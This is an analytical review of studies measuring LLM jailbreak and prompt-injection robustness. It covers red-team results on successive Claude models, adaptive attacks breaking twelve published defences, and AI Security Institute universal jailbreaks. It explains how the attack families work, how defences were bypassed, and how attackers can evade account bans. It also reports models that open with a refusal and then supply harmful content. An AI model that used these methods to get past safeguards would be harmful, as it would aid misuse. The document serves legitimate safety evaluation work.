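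The judge is a serious weakness. When the team checked it against human labels, it called 16.4% of the harmful replies safe and 37.9% of the safe replies harmful. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark. If the judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of all safe replies, the measured unsafe rate would be at least 37.9% even if every reply were safe, but it was only 18.65% under attack. The human-labelled sample probably contained harder cases, since it came from attacks on just 15 requests. Nobody can use these rates to correct the published scores, and the researchers say the scores aren't precise estimates.

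The gap has the same flaw as the performance drop rate that Liu and colleagues used. It can shrink just because a model gives more unsafe replies to plain requests, so readers need the rates of unsafe replies to both plain requests and jailbreak attempts.

Version 1.0 doesn't compare successive generations of any model, so it can't show whether newer ones are more robust. But its design would suit that question well if MLCommons tested old and new models together. MLCommons keeps the attack prompts and the details of the judge private, which makes it harder for developers to train on the test.

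### A checklist for claims of progress

These questions help to assess any claim that a new model is more robust than its predecessor:

- Did the same team test dated versions of both models on the same requests, and does it report results for each attack as well as the average?
- How many tries did each request get, and does the rate count attempts or requests?
- What did the judge count as a success, and how often was it wrong about each model's replies?
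- Were the temperature, system prompt and safeguards the same, and do they match what users get?
- Could the developer have trained on the attacks, or did the testers choose them because they broke the old model?
- Did anyone search for new attacks on the new model with the same attacker and budget?
- Does the new model still answer harmless requests as often as the old one did?

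## Three successive Anthropic models under the same attacks

One of the few tests that meet most of these conditions compares three Anthropic models, and the newest did worst. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) sent the same 7,826 harmful requests to Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and had the same five judges assess the replies. Franco heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The first version, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, came out on 15 June 2026, and Franco added Fable 5.1 after its release in September.

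The three models are in date order but come from two product lines. Fable models are more capable than Opus models and have stricter safeguards. Fable 5.1 is a point release of Fable 5, but the direct successor to Opus 4.8 is Opus 5, which Franco didn't test.

### How the test worked

The requests cover ten categories of harm, from privacy to cybersecurity to child safety, with 55 subcategories. Franco used four families of attack. Two of them, TAP and PAIR, are automated searches. TAP is a tree search that refines the best of several prompts for up to three rounds. PAP, a persuasion attack, rewrites each request once, without adapting to the reply. The fourth, h4rm3l, consists of six static templates, including encodings and a DAN-style persona. The attacks were written by open-weight models without their refusal training, so that they wouldn't decline the task.

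A quick scorer flagged possible successes during the attack, and five models from five companies then reviewed the flagged replies. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five models rated the reply harmful.

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 faced all four families. Fable 5.1 faced only tree search and persuasion, because Franco abandoned its PAIR run over the cost and never started the static templates. These are the success rates, in per cent:

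| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP) | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Both together | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| Static templates (h4rm3l) | 0.17 | 0.04 | not run |

PAIR succeeded 7.66% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 4.70% on Fable 5, but the runs covered different parts of the request set, so these rates are only roughly comparable.

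The static templates almost never worked in nearly 47,000 attempts on each of two models. Franco takes this as evidence that adaptive attacks are now the main danger. But the persuasion attack doesn't adapt to the target either, and it did nearly as well as the tree search on Fable 5.1. The templates mostly hide a request or put it in a stock format, whereas persuasion gives a new, plausible reason for it in ordinary language. That difference seems to matter at least as much as feedback from the target.

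The claim that Fable 5.1 is the least robust of the three is based on the third row, which is a plain average of the two rows above it. Under tree search, Fable 5.1 and Opus 4.8 differ by only 18 successes out of 7,826, which chance could easily produce. Fable 5.1's last place therefore depends on the persuasion results and on their counting for half of the average.

### Counting only the requests that got an answer

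Across the two attacks, Opus 4.8 gave a non-empty reply to 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Empty replies can't be harmful, so they lower the attacks' success rate against a model.

Franco therefore recalculated the rates for answered attempts only. Dividing the original rate by the new one gives the share of attempts that each model answered under each attack:

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
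|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search: answered | 84% | 52% | 73% |
| Tree search: harmful, if answered | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion: answered | 98% | 61% | 80% |
| Persuasion: harmful, if answered | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Under tree search, Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 nearly disappears after adjusting for how often each model answered. If Fable 5 had answered 84% of the attempts, as Opus 4.8 did, and 9.7% of its answers had still been harmful, about 8.2% of all attempts would have produced a harmful answer, close to Opus 4.8's 8.5%.

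Fable 5.1 still comes last, and the recalculation explains only part of its decline from Fable 5. If Fable 5 had answered as often as Fable 5.1, attacks on it would have succeeded about 7.1% of the time instead of 5.0%. The other 1.7 points of the gap exist because Fable 5.1's answers were harmful more often. Franco writes in the list of caveats that this remaining gap is "exactly zero", but the study's table shows that 9.7% of Fable 5's answers were harmful, compared with 12.1% of Fable 5.1's. With several thousand answered attempts per model, that difference is too large to put down to chance.

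The recalculation changes almost nothing for persuasion attacks. Fable 5.1's answers were harmful about 14 times as often as Fable 5's and three times as often as Opus 4.8's. Franco concludes that these models differ mainly in how well they resist persuasive framing.

The recalculation also has a weakness, because each model answered a different set of requests. If Fable 5's safeguards stopped the most dangerous requests, the remaining ones were milder than those Opus 4.8 answered, so the two rates come from tests that weren't equally hard. A cleaner comparison would use only the requests that all three models answered.

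### Stricter and looser judging

Because Franco kept every judge's verdict, it is possible to see how the ranking depends on the number of judges who must agree. These are the success rates for tree search and persuasion together, in per cent:

| Judges who must call the reply harmful | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 10.39 | 4.45 | 9.91 |
| At least 2 | 9.91 | 4.13 | 9.75 |
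| At least 3 | 8.68 | 3.53 | 9.35 |
| At least 4 (the study's rule) | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| All 5 | 1.37 | 0.82 | 4.11 |

Fable 5 is the most robust at every threshold. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 are nearly tied at the two loosest thresholds, with Opus 4.8 slightly worse. As more judges have to agree, Fable 5.1 falls increasingly behind both other models. When all five have to agree, its attack success rate is three times Opus 4.8's and five times Fable 5's.

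In the table, moving from four judges to five cuts Opus 4.8's rate to less than a quarter of its previous value but Fable 5.1's only by half, although Franco describes the reduction as similar for every model. The panel was therefore unanimous on a larger share of Fable 5.1's failures, which makes a lenient judge an unlikely explanation for its result.

One of the five judges, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated only 20% of the flagged replies harmful, while the other four rated 58% to 67% of them harmful. Because Gemini usually voted no, an attempt normally needed votes from all four other judges to meet the four-of-five threshold. The last row of the table largely shows how often Gemini agreed with them.

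The first row, which uses the loosest threshold, nearly reproduces the quick scorer's own count, because the judges reviewed only the replies it had flagged and at least one judge agreed with nearly all of those flags. For Fable 5.1's tree search, Franco used a different scorer, the attacking model itself. The panel confirmed 94% of its flags, compared with 54% on Opus 4.8 and 60% on Fable 5, where the scorer was a Qwen model. The new scorer was apparently much more selective and may have missed some successful attacks. That would make Fable 5.1 look better than it is, especially at the loose thresholds where it ranks ahead of Opus 4.8.

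Changing the judges alone also lowered the study's measured success rates. In Franco's June version, three judges decided by majority vote, and tree search had success rates of 11.51% on Opus 4.8 and 6.10% on Fable 5. With the new panel, the rates for the same two campaigns fell to 8.52% and 5.02%. One of the original judges had confirmed at least 99% of the flagged replies, so in practice a reply needed only one more vote to count as a success.

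### Weak points that move

The overall rates hide large shifts between subjects. The results below cover five of the ten categories, again for tree search and persuasion together and in per cent. Figures that Franco doesn't state directly come from the study's counts of successes.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 9.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Child safety | 10.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
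| Criminal and economic | 8.2 | 1.7 | 13.5 |
| Ethical and social | 5.5 | 4.4 | 12.6 |
| Information and politics | 3.5 | 3.8 | 7.2 |

Fable 5 resisted jailbreaks on cybersecurity requests far better than Opus 4.8, and Fable 5.1 kept almost all of the gain. Attacks on requests about developing software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. For phishing and ransomware requests, attacks succeeded 26.7% of the time on Opus 4.8 and only three times in total on the two Fable models.

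Fable 5.1's worst subcategories were psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, white-collar crime, at 31.7%, and violence or gore, at 27.6%. Franco points out that it is easy to give a respectable reason for asking about these subjects, since researchers study coercion and novelists write violent scenes. Fable 5's main weakness was misinformation, at 21.7%, the highest rate for that category among the three models.

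Child safety failures barely fell between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, from 77 to 75 across the two attacks. Franco presents the category as a success for targeted repair because the success rate of tree search fell from 10.2% to 5.5%, but the number of successful persuasion attacks rose from one to 34, which offset nearly all of that improvement.

The category results are more useful than the averages for choosing between these models. Fable 5.1 is far safer than Opus 4.8 on hacking but less safe on fraud.

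### A different attacker for the newest model

The most serious objection to the ranking is that Fable 5.1 may have faced a harder test than the other two models, because a newer model wrote the attacks on it. In the first round, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters wrote the attacks on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, Franco switched to a Qwen3.8 model with 27 billion parameters because the Qwen3 model was no longer the strongest available.

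Franco gives three reasons to doubt that this explains the whole gap. The two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family. A stronger attacker shouldn't make a model look safer, yet the tree search succeeded less often on child safety. A stronger attacker should also do better at everything, but the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 was very uneven.

The argument from size is weak because newer models are often much more capable than older ones of the same size. The child-safety result shows that the model itself probably improved in that area, but it doesn't rule out a large effect from the attacker in other areas.

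The uneven rise in successes across attacks is a better argument, even without the mistaken zero. Successes rose about 18-fold under persuasion, from 33 to 597, but only 1.7-fold under tree search, from 393 to 685. The first-round results of the tree search count against the explanation that the attacker's skill matters more when it gets a single try, because a search can recover from a poor first prompt. In that round, before the attacker had seen any feedback, successes rose by about half, from 247 on Fable 5 to 364 on Fable 5.1. (The Fable 5 figure comes from the older, looser panel, so the true increase is probably somewhat larger.) A new attacker that was simply a better writer should have raised first-round successes much more, though it could still be particularly good at persuasion.

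Fable 5.1 had 1,282 successful attacks against it and Opus 4.8 had 902. If the new attacker affected only the persuasion results, it would have to account for 380 of the 597 persuasion successes against Fable 5.1, or nearly two-thirds, to explain the whole difference. It couldn't explain the difference between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 this way, because Fable 5.1 had more failures under tree search alone than Fable 5 had under both attacks. But the new attacker also wrote the tree-search prompts, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much it could have changed the result.

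Franco suggests attacking Fable 5 again with the newer model, which nobody has done. An even easier check is possible for persuasion. Those prompts don't depend on the target's replies, so a tester could send the same ones to all three models, and differences between attackers wouldn't affect the comparison.

Other evidence on the change from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 is mixed. In Anthropic's own tests of plain harmful requests without a system prompt, 94.67% of Fable 5.1's replies were harmless, compared with 96.94% of Fable 5's. With Claude.ai's system prompt, the rates were practically identical. These results support a modest decline for customers who use the model through the API, as Franco did. But Anthropic's automated audit found that Fable 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation about as readily as Fable 5, which is hard to reconcile with an 18-fold increase in susceptibility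 to persuasion. Fable 5.1 probably resists these attacks less well than Fable 5 did, but the size of the decline is very uncertain. It is less certain that Fable 5.1 is also less robust than Opus 4.8.

Some separate evidence supports the earlier step, from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, which used one attacker throughout. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* reports that 130 jailbreaks from the organisation's catalogue worked on Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing it, and 0DIN expected the figure of 11 to rise.

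### What an empty reply means

Franco treats empty replies as the model declining to engage, but a separate classifier may often have caused them. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, when a Fable model's classifiers block a request before any text appears, the customer gets a normal response with nothing in it. A refusal written by the model contains text, so it would count as an answer in Franco's figures. If classifiers caused most of the empty replies, Fable 5's low answer rate mainly reflects how broadly they were set to block, and the answered-only rates come closer to describing the model itself.

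On that reading, the study may have compared a model behind one set of safeguards with models behind another. Franco notes that the study doesn't model production safeguards such as output filters and would therefore overstate real-world success. But anyone who used the Fable models through Anthropic's ordinary interface would have met at least some of those classifiers.

The guide doesn't list Opus 4.8 among the models with these classifiers, so the model's empty replies, about 9% of the total, probably had another cause. They may have come from technical failures or from a filter in the service Franco used to reach the models. Either could also explain some of the Fable models' empty replies.

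Anthropic had also made the classifiers less likely to block harmless work by the time it released Fable 5.1. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports a 60% cut in false positives from the cybersecurity safeguards. This can explain only part of the 20-point rise in the answer rate. About 9% of Franco's requests concern cybersecurity, so even going from blocking all of them to blocking none would add only about nine points.

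A blocked request can also go to another model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that this happens by default in Anthropic's apps, but that API customers have to set it up. Franco's results suggest that this switching was off. Blocked cybersecurity requests currently go to Opus 4.8, which had by far the worst cybersecurity results in the study, so the Fable models' rates would have been much higher if it had answered their blocked requests. App users may get those answers from Opus 4.8, though its abilities are less dangerous.

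Franco published the first results three days after Anthropic suspended Fable 5, so the study almost certainly tested the launch version. Fable 5 already did very well on cybersecurity in these tests, so a retest with July's cybersecurity classifier might not give very different results, though nothing in the study shows this.

### How harmful the harmful replies were

No one has checked the judges' verdicts against a large sample of human labels. Franco read a small random sample of replies from the persuasion attack on Fable 5.1 and found that about a fifth opened like refusals. Most of these then supplied what the request asked for. One reply began by declining to help with emotional abuse, then listed manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". Franco counts such replies as jailbreaks and warns that a judge that reads only the opening would misclassify them. Anthropic describes the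 same behaviour in its own tests of the model.

The sample included only replies that all five judges had called harmful, which are the least likely to have been misjudged. It is therefore weak evidence about the other half of Fable 5.1's failures, on which one judge disagreed. Readers can also find lists of manipulation tactics in self-help books, so some of the 45.6% rate for psychological manipulation may consist of replies that technically fulfil a forbidden request but give an abuser very little help. This doubt applies less to the cybersecurity results, where the two Fable models did well.

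### Fable 5.2

Anthropic released the next version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), with a system card that Mowshowitz reviews at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). No one independent seems to have tested Fable 5.2 yet against the same attacks as its predecessors, so it is unknown whether Anthropic has fixed the weakness to persuasion.

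## Whether the gains hold against attackers who adapt

The tree search that Franco ran on the Claude models adapts to each reply, but it is not tailored to Anthropic's safeguards. A determined attacker would study the safeguards first and look for something they miss. Defences that stop nearly all known attacks have repeatedly failed against people who do this, so a gain on fixed or general-purpose tests may not last.

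### Why the order matters

Developers build a defence with certain attacks in mind. Testing it on those attacks or similar ones mainly shows that it does what they built it to do. Real attackers can probe the defence before they choose an attack, and Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a convincing test must let attackers do the same. They take this standard from computer security, where designers assume that the attacker knows how the system works and has plenty of computing power.

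Image-recognition researchers learned over many years that defences need to be tested against attacks adapted to them. Slight changes to a picture can make a program mislabel it, and leading conferences regularly published defences that other researchers then broke with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues think that language-model researchers have forgotten this lesson. Many papers on new defences test them against a fixed list of old attacks, and others use a general-purpose attack such as GCG without adjusting it to the defence.

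Language models are also harder to test than image models. Algorithms that need little computation find attacks on image models far better than any person can, but the algorithms for attacking language models are slow and unreliable, and skilled people routinely outperform them. GCG, one of these algorithms, uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to produce a string of only 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). A defence may therefore survive GCG only because GCG is a weak attack.

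### Twelve defences before and after

The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 defences. The developers of most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. The team used four kinds of attacker:

- The gradient attack works much like GCG.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model proposes attacks, receives a score for each one and learns from the scores.
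- The search attack keeps the most promising attempts and has a language model rewrite them, round after round.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition.

None of these ideas was new. For each defence, the team chose the attack that looked most likely to work, tuned it and gave it a large computing budget. These are the best success rates that the automated attacks reached:

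| Type of defence | Name | Success rate after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Spotlighting | over 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI | over 90% |
| | PromptGuard | over 90% |
| | Model Armor | over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden check | MELON | 95% |
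| | Data Sentinel | bypassed in every case |

By contrast, a standard set of static attacks had success rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% against MetaSecAlign.

The first group of defences adds text to the prompt to keep the model on task or steer it away from harmful answers. The second trains the model on examples of attacks, and the third uses another program to flag suspicious text. The hidden checks use a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about to detect signs that outside text has taken control of the model.

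Keeping a defence's design secret can add little protection. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence, and 95% of the time when the attacker had full details of how it works.

Human competitors did even better than the programs. They produced 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON. In the scenarios that both faced, the search attack succeeded in 69% and the competitors in all of them. That comparison somewhat favours the people, because it counts a scenario as broken if any one of hundreds of competitors succeeded.

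### How far this applies to jailbreaks of commercial systems

Only two of the 12 defences, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks. The team tested the other ten against prompt injection. Both jailbreak defences failed almost completely, but two is a small sample.

The 12 defenses also don't include a full set of safeguards like those around Claude or ChatGPT. Three of the four detectors are small classifiers that look for suspicious text, and the search attack had access to their confidence scores. Nobody monitored for suspicious accounts. But Nasr and colleagues found that combining several detectors didn't solve the problem, which suggests that adding layers may not be enough. They still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks.

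More importantly, the study didn't try to measure how hard each defence was to break. A defence that fell in a minute and one that lasted a week would both count as broken. The results in the table are therefore consistent with newer systems being much harder to break, but they undermine any claim of progress that rests on static tests alone.

Nasr and colleagues point out that training image models on a fixed collection of attacks gave little protection against new ones. Training that searched for new attacks as it ran did help, but only against the kinds of attack it searched for. OpenAI's training of GPT-6 Astra, which used automated attackers such as GPT-Red, seems closer to the second approach.

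Astra's better results against attackers that adjust over a conversation also come from a demanding test. OpenAI gave the attackers a fixed number of attempts and counted the model as successful only if it gave no unsafe help in any of them. But these attackers came from OpenAI's earlier red-teaming exercises, and an outsider might try something quite different.

### What specialists found in recent systems

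By December 2025, the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. These jailbreaks reliably extracted forbidden information that was about as accurate as the answers of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

The Institute got the same result with GPT-5.5 in 2026. In six hours, its testers developed a universal jailbreak that produced forbidden content for every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the Institute couldn't check whether the final set-up worked because the version it received had a configuration problem. Other outside testers also attacked the cyber safeguards, and OpenAI reports that the final version blocked every serious jailbreak they had found and verified.

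In biology testing, persistent expert red-teamers could get GPT-5.5 itself to fail, but a separate classifier identified the most serious jailbreaks. The version OpenAI released blocked every jailbreak the testers had verified.

The Institute tested GPT-5.6 in rounds, reporting jailbreaks to OpenAI and attacking again after OpenAI strengthened the system. In each round it found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity, often within hours. Some worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, without seeming to make the model less capable. OpenAI worked to block the specific attacks before launch, but the repeated failures suggest that the repairs left the underlying weakness in place.

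The Institute's testers had access that customers don't have. They could read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, the exact wording of the policy it enforces and the classifiers' results during testing. In earlier work on biology safeguards, OpenAI had also given the Institute versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and had switched off certain protections so that the testers could examine the others separately.

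This access makes the results harder to apply to ordinary attackers, who would probably need longer to find the same jailbreaks. But it's a sensible way to test, because a company has only a few weeks before a launch, while outsiders can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale and may learn a lot about the safeguards. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defence for much the same reason.

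The results for GPT-6 Astra were better. The four private organisations found no severe jailbreak, even though they could see which safeguards had blocked each attempt. In its own searches, OpenAI did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it added protections against them. The system card doesn't report jailbreak testing by the AI Security Institute, whose specialists had broken the two previous models.

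The Institute's later tests don't settle the question either. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measures what the models can do with their cyber safeguards switched off, so it provides no evidence of how well those safeguards work. The fully safeguarded GPT-6.2 Astra got a perfect score in SecureBio's screening test, which is reassuring about the requests in that test, but refusing a set of benchmark requests is much easier than resisting an expert who keeps changing the attack.

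### Why the results don't form a trend line

The main results for the OpenAI systems are as follows:

| System and testers | Subject | Special access | Effort and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity | Not stated | Universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work |
| GPT-5.5, expert red-teamers | Biology | Not stated | Model failed under sustained attack, but the full system blocked the verified serious jailbreaks |
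| GPT-5.6, AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity | Monitor's reasoning, policy wording and live classifier verdicts | Universal jailbreaks in every round, often within hours |
| GPT-5.6, four private organisations | Cybersecurity and biology | Monitor's reasoning and live classifier verdicts | More than a month of testing; OpenAI addressed all findings before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra, four private organisations | Cybersecurity; others not stated | Feedback on which safeguards blocked an attempt | No jailbreak met OpenAI's criteria; hours not stated |

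The Institute needed seven hours to jailbreak an unnamed 2025 system on biology and six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 on cybersecurity. These times don't show that progress has stopped, because the subject can matter more than the model. Davies describes a single model that took about five hours to jailbreak on biology and about ten minutes on other subjects. If ten minutes was typical outside biology, six hours for cybersecurity would be a large improvement.

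The time needed to break a system also depends on access, because testers who can see why a classifier blocked an attempt can fix the attack much faster than those who have to guess. A system that testers broke in three hours with this information could be more robust than one they broke in six hours without it. OpenAI gives no total time for GPT-5.6 beyond "often developed within hours", so it isn't clear which of the two models took longer to break.

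The testers also get better. OpenAI says that its outside red-teamers build up knowledge and techniques over many launches. If robustness stayed the same, they would therefore tend to break each new system faster. If the time needed stays constant, defenders could be improving about as fast as attackers.

The criteria for counting a jailbreak also changed between GPT-5.6 and Astra. For GPT-5.6, a jailbreak passed the private testers' first check if it produced forbidden output on several examples. For Astra, OpenAI first looked at how much forbidden behaviour the jailbreak unlocked, then at whether the model could still do the work well. A jailbreak that passed the GPT-5.6 check might therefore fail the Astra one. The lack of qualifying jailbreaks for Astra probably reflects better safeguards, but the change in criteria could explain some of the difference.

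Finally, hours of effort by different people aren't interchangeable. The 183 people who failed to break Anthropic's prototype classifiers spent about 3,000 hours in total, an average of about 16 each. Much of that time may have gone to many people trying the same unsuccessful ideas, so the total may overstate how much more demanding this test was than one lasting seven hours. The AI Security Institute's specialists, who attack these systems for a living, found several attacks when they worked with Anthropic on its classifiers, though they may have tested a different version.

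Measuring the trend properly would require equally skilled teams to attack old and new systems at about the same time, with the same requests, access and stopping rule. The old system would also need its original safeguards, which may no longer exist. Without such a test, the results support only the narrower conclusion that specialists could still break leading systems in mid-2026, and that they needed hours to break at least some of them.

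### Automated attackers

The cost of expert time matters less if a program can do the expert's work. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025, people still clearly outperformed the search program. OpenAI has since run automated attacks on a large scale, using more than 700,000 GPU-hours for GPT-5.6. For Astra, it reports about 200,000 GPU-hours for one part of the work. That figure excludes the computing used by the attacking models, so it doesn't show that OpenAI searched less.

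OpenAI also reports that newer attackers such as GPT-Red achieve more with the same amount of computing. This helps defenders, who can find and fix weaknesses before a launch. But an amount of computing that wasn't enough to break a system last year might be enough this year, even if the system hasn't changed.

OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks in Astra, while the four private organisations reported none that qualified. This is weak evidence that automated attackers may be catching up with people, because the private organisations used automated methods too, and much of OpenAI's internal testing could use Astra's private reasoning and the safeguard policies. An outsider with the same attacking program would have only the replies to work from. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the jailbreaks it found would have met the criteria it set for the private testers.

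### Whether a higher cost is enough

OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model, and aims to make finding one take "considerable time and effort". The case for this goal is that most people who might misuse a model aren't experts. If a model is hard enough to jailbreak, someone who tries a few prompts from the internet and gives up after an hour will fail, even though a jailbreak exists.

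A long search also puts the attacker's account at risk. Suppose each failed attempt has a probability q of getting the account banned, and the attempts are independent. The chance of making n failed attempts without a ban is:

(1 − q)^n

If q is 1%, an attacker has about a 90% chance of making 10 failed attempts without being caught, but only about a 0.7% chance of making 500. Even a monitor that misses 99 out of 100 failed attempts would therefore make a long search from one account very difficult. An attack like GCG, which uses 256,000 queries, would be hopeless if the attacker had to run it directly on the product. Testers like the Institute's don't face this problem, because the company has invited them to attack the system.

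By the same calculation, this protection hardly affects someone who already has a working jailbreak and needs only a few attempts. If one expert finds a jailbreak and publishes it, everyone else can skip the search. That is how the Institute broke its 2024 system in 10 minutes. The difficulty of finding a jailbreak therefore protects the system only until one is shared. After that, safety depends on how quickly the developer notices and repairs the weakness.

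Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts, or develop an attack on an open-weight model and hope it works on the target model too. OpenAI's list of threats includes people who split a harmful project into harmless-looking steps across different sessions and accounts. For users it considers high-risk, the company now gives its monitors more context and makes Astra refuse a wider range of requests. But it calls account bans a coarse tool, because security researchers can look very much like attackers.

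As jailbreaks become harder, some attackers may instead steal accounts that have looser limits. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals such accounts through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (code showing that a software flaw is usable) under its normal limits and 92% under Daybreak Blue, so anyone who took over a vetted account would have much less need of a jailbreak. Even under the looser limits, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of the requests in a broader test of advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI includes stolen accounts in its threat planning and requires individual members of the programme to use stronger account security.

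Raising the cost of a jailbreak does least to deter well-funded groups. Six hours of an expert's time is a trivial expense for a government or a large criminal organisation. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as truly secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics chips can break it in a day. None of the systems that the AI Security Institute broke within hours meets that standard, even if it was much harder to break than its predecessor.

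The standard is right for deciding whether a safeguard can be the only barrier to a catastrophe, but too strict for deciding whether it is useful. A jailbreak that takes more effort to find will stop some people, slow down others and give the developer more chances to notice them. It is uncertain how many people it stops, and the Institute's published timings cover only experts. To measure the benefit, a study would have to give ordinary users a fixed amount of time, access to jailbreaks already online and accounts that the developer can ban.

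## Whether general capability or targeted defence produces the gains

Experts now need hours to break the best-defended systems, and there are two main explanations: models have become more capable, or companies have put money and effort into defences. A more capable model should be better at recognising a disguised harmful request, so jailbreak resistance would improve along with its other abilities. If capability is the main cause, every company's next model should be harder to jailbreak on every subject, but if targeted defence is, the gains will appear only where companies have invested in it.

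Davies recalls that people in the field once expected slightly smarter models to resist jailbreaks simply because they would understand the situation and refuse. The AI Security Institute, where Davies works, hasn't seen strong evidence of this in its testing.

### A weak correlation

The Institute compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition that it ran with the security company Gray Swan. It found that GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097).

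*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a month-long competition in spring 2025 in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules in 44 simulated deployments. More than 60,000 attempts worked. The organisers then ran 4,700 of the attacks on 19 models to see how often each model failed.

An R² of about 0.1 means that a straight-line fit on GPQA scores accounts for about 10% of the variation in robustness. The correlation is the square root, about 0.31, so the more capable models tended to be somewhat more robust. But there were large exceptions. GPT-4.5 was far larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly harder to attack, and o3-mini and o4-mini had similar abilities but very different robustness. The researchers saw a similarly weak pattern when they plotted robustness against release date.

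Nineteen models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If the Institute's figure covers all of them, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.67, which includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one. The models also come from many companies with different training methods. Greater capability could improve resistance among each company's own models and still appear almost unrelated to resistance in the pooled data, because larger differences between companies would hide the effect.

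A second competition, with about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, gives a hint of this (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). GPQA scores and attack success had a correlation of −0.31, almost the same strength as before and again too weak to rule out chance (p = 0.3). Within the Claude family, though, attacks succeeded less often on the more capable models, as the capability explanation predicts: 0.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5. That is only three models, and only Haiku reasoned before acting. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, which come from different companies, both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

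*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a correlation of −0.28 across 19 models, using a different capability test. Three results in the same direction make a small real effect more likely, though the studies share some models. All three deal largely or entirely with prompt injection, so they are less direct evidence about jailbreaks.

### Size alone and training against attacks

Outsiders can't hold a company's defence spending constant while varying its models' capability. Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025), from FAR.AI and academic institutions, came closer by doing the training themselves. Their paper, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers Pythia models from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion.

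Most of the experiments tested classifiers, which labelled emails as spam, for example, or film reviews as positive. An attack succeeded if it made a model change a correct label. The team used three attacks that add a string to the end of the input: random tokens, GCG, and BEAST, which builds its string one token at a time and keeps the most promising versions.

Size alone did not reliably protect models. On film reviews, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, one 50-fold increase in size made the attack more successful, and on a task about word lengths, size made no difference. In a test with harmful requests, however, larger Qwen chat models were steadily more robust. Those models had already received safety training, and the researchers suspect that larger models learn more from it.

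The team then tried adversarial training. In each round it attacked the current model, added the new attacks to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute.

Capability helped the training carry over to some new attacks. Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST. When the attack string moved from the end of the input to 90% of the way through it, large models kept most of their resistance, while small models kept much less. When the string moved to the beginning, no model reliably resisted the attack.

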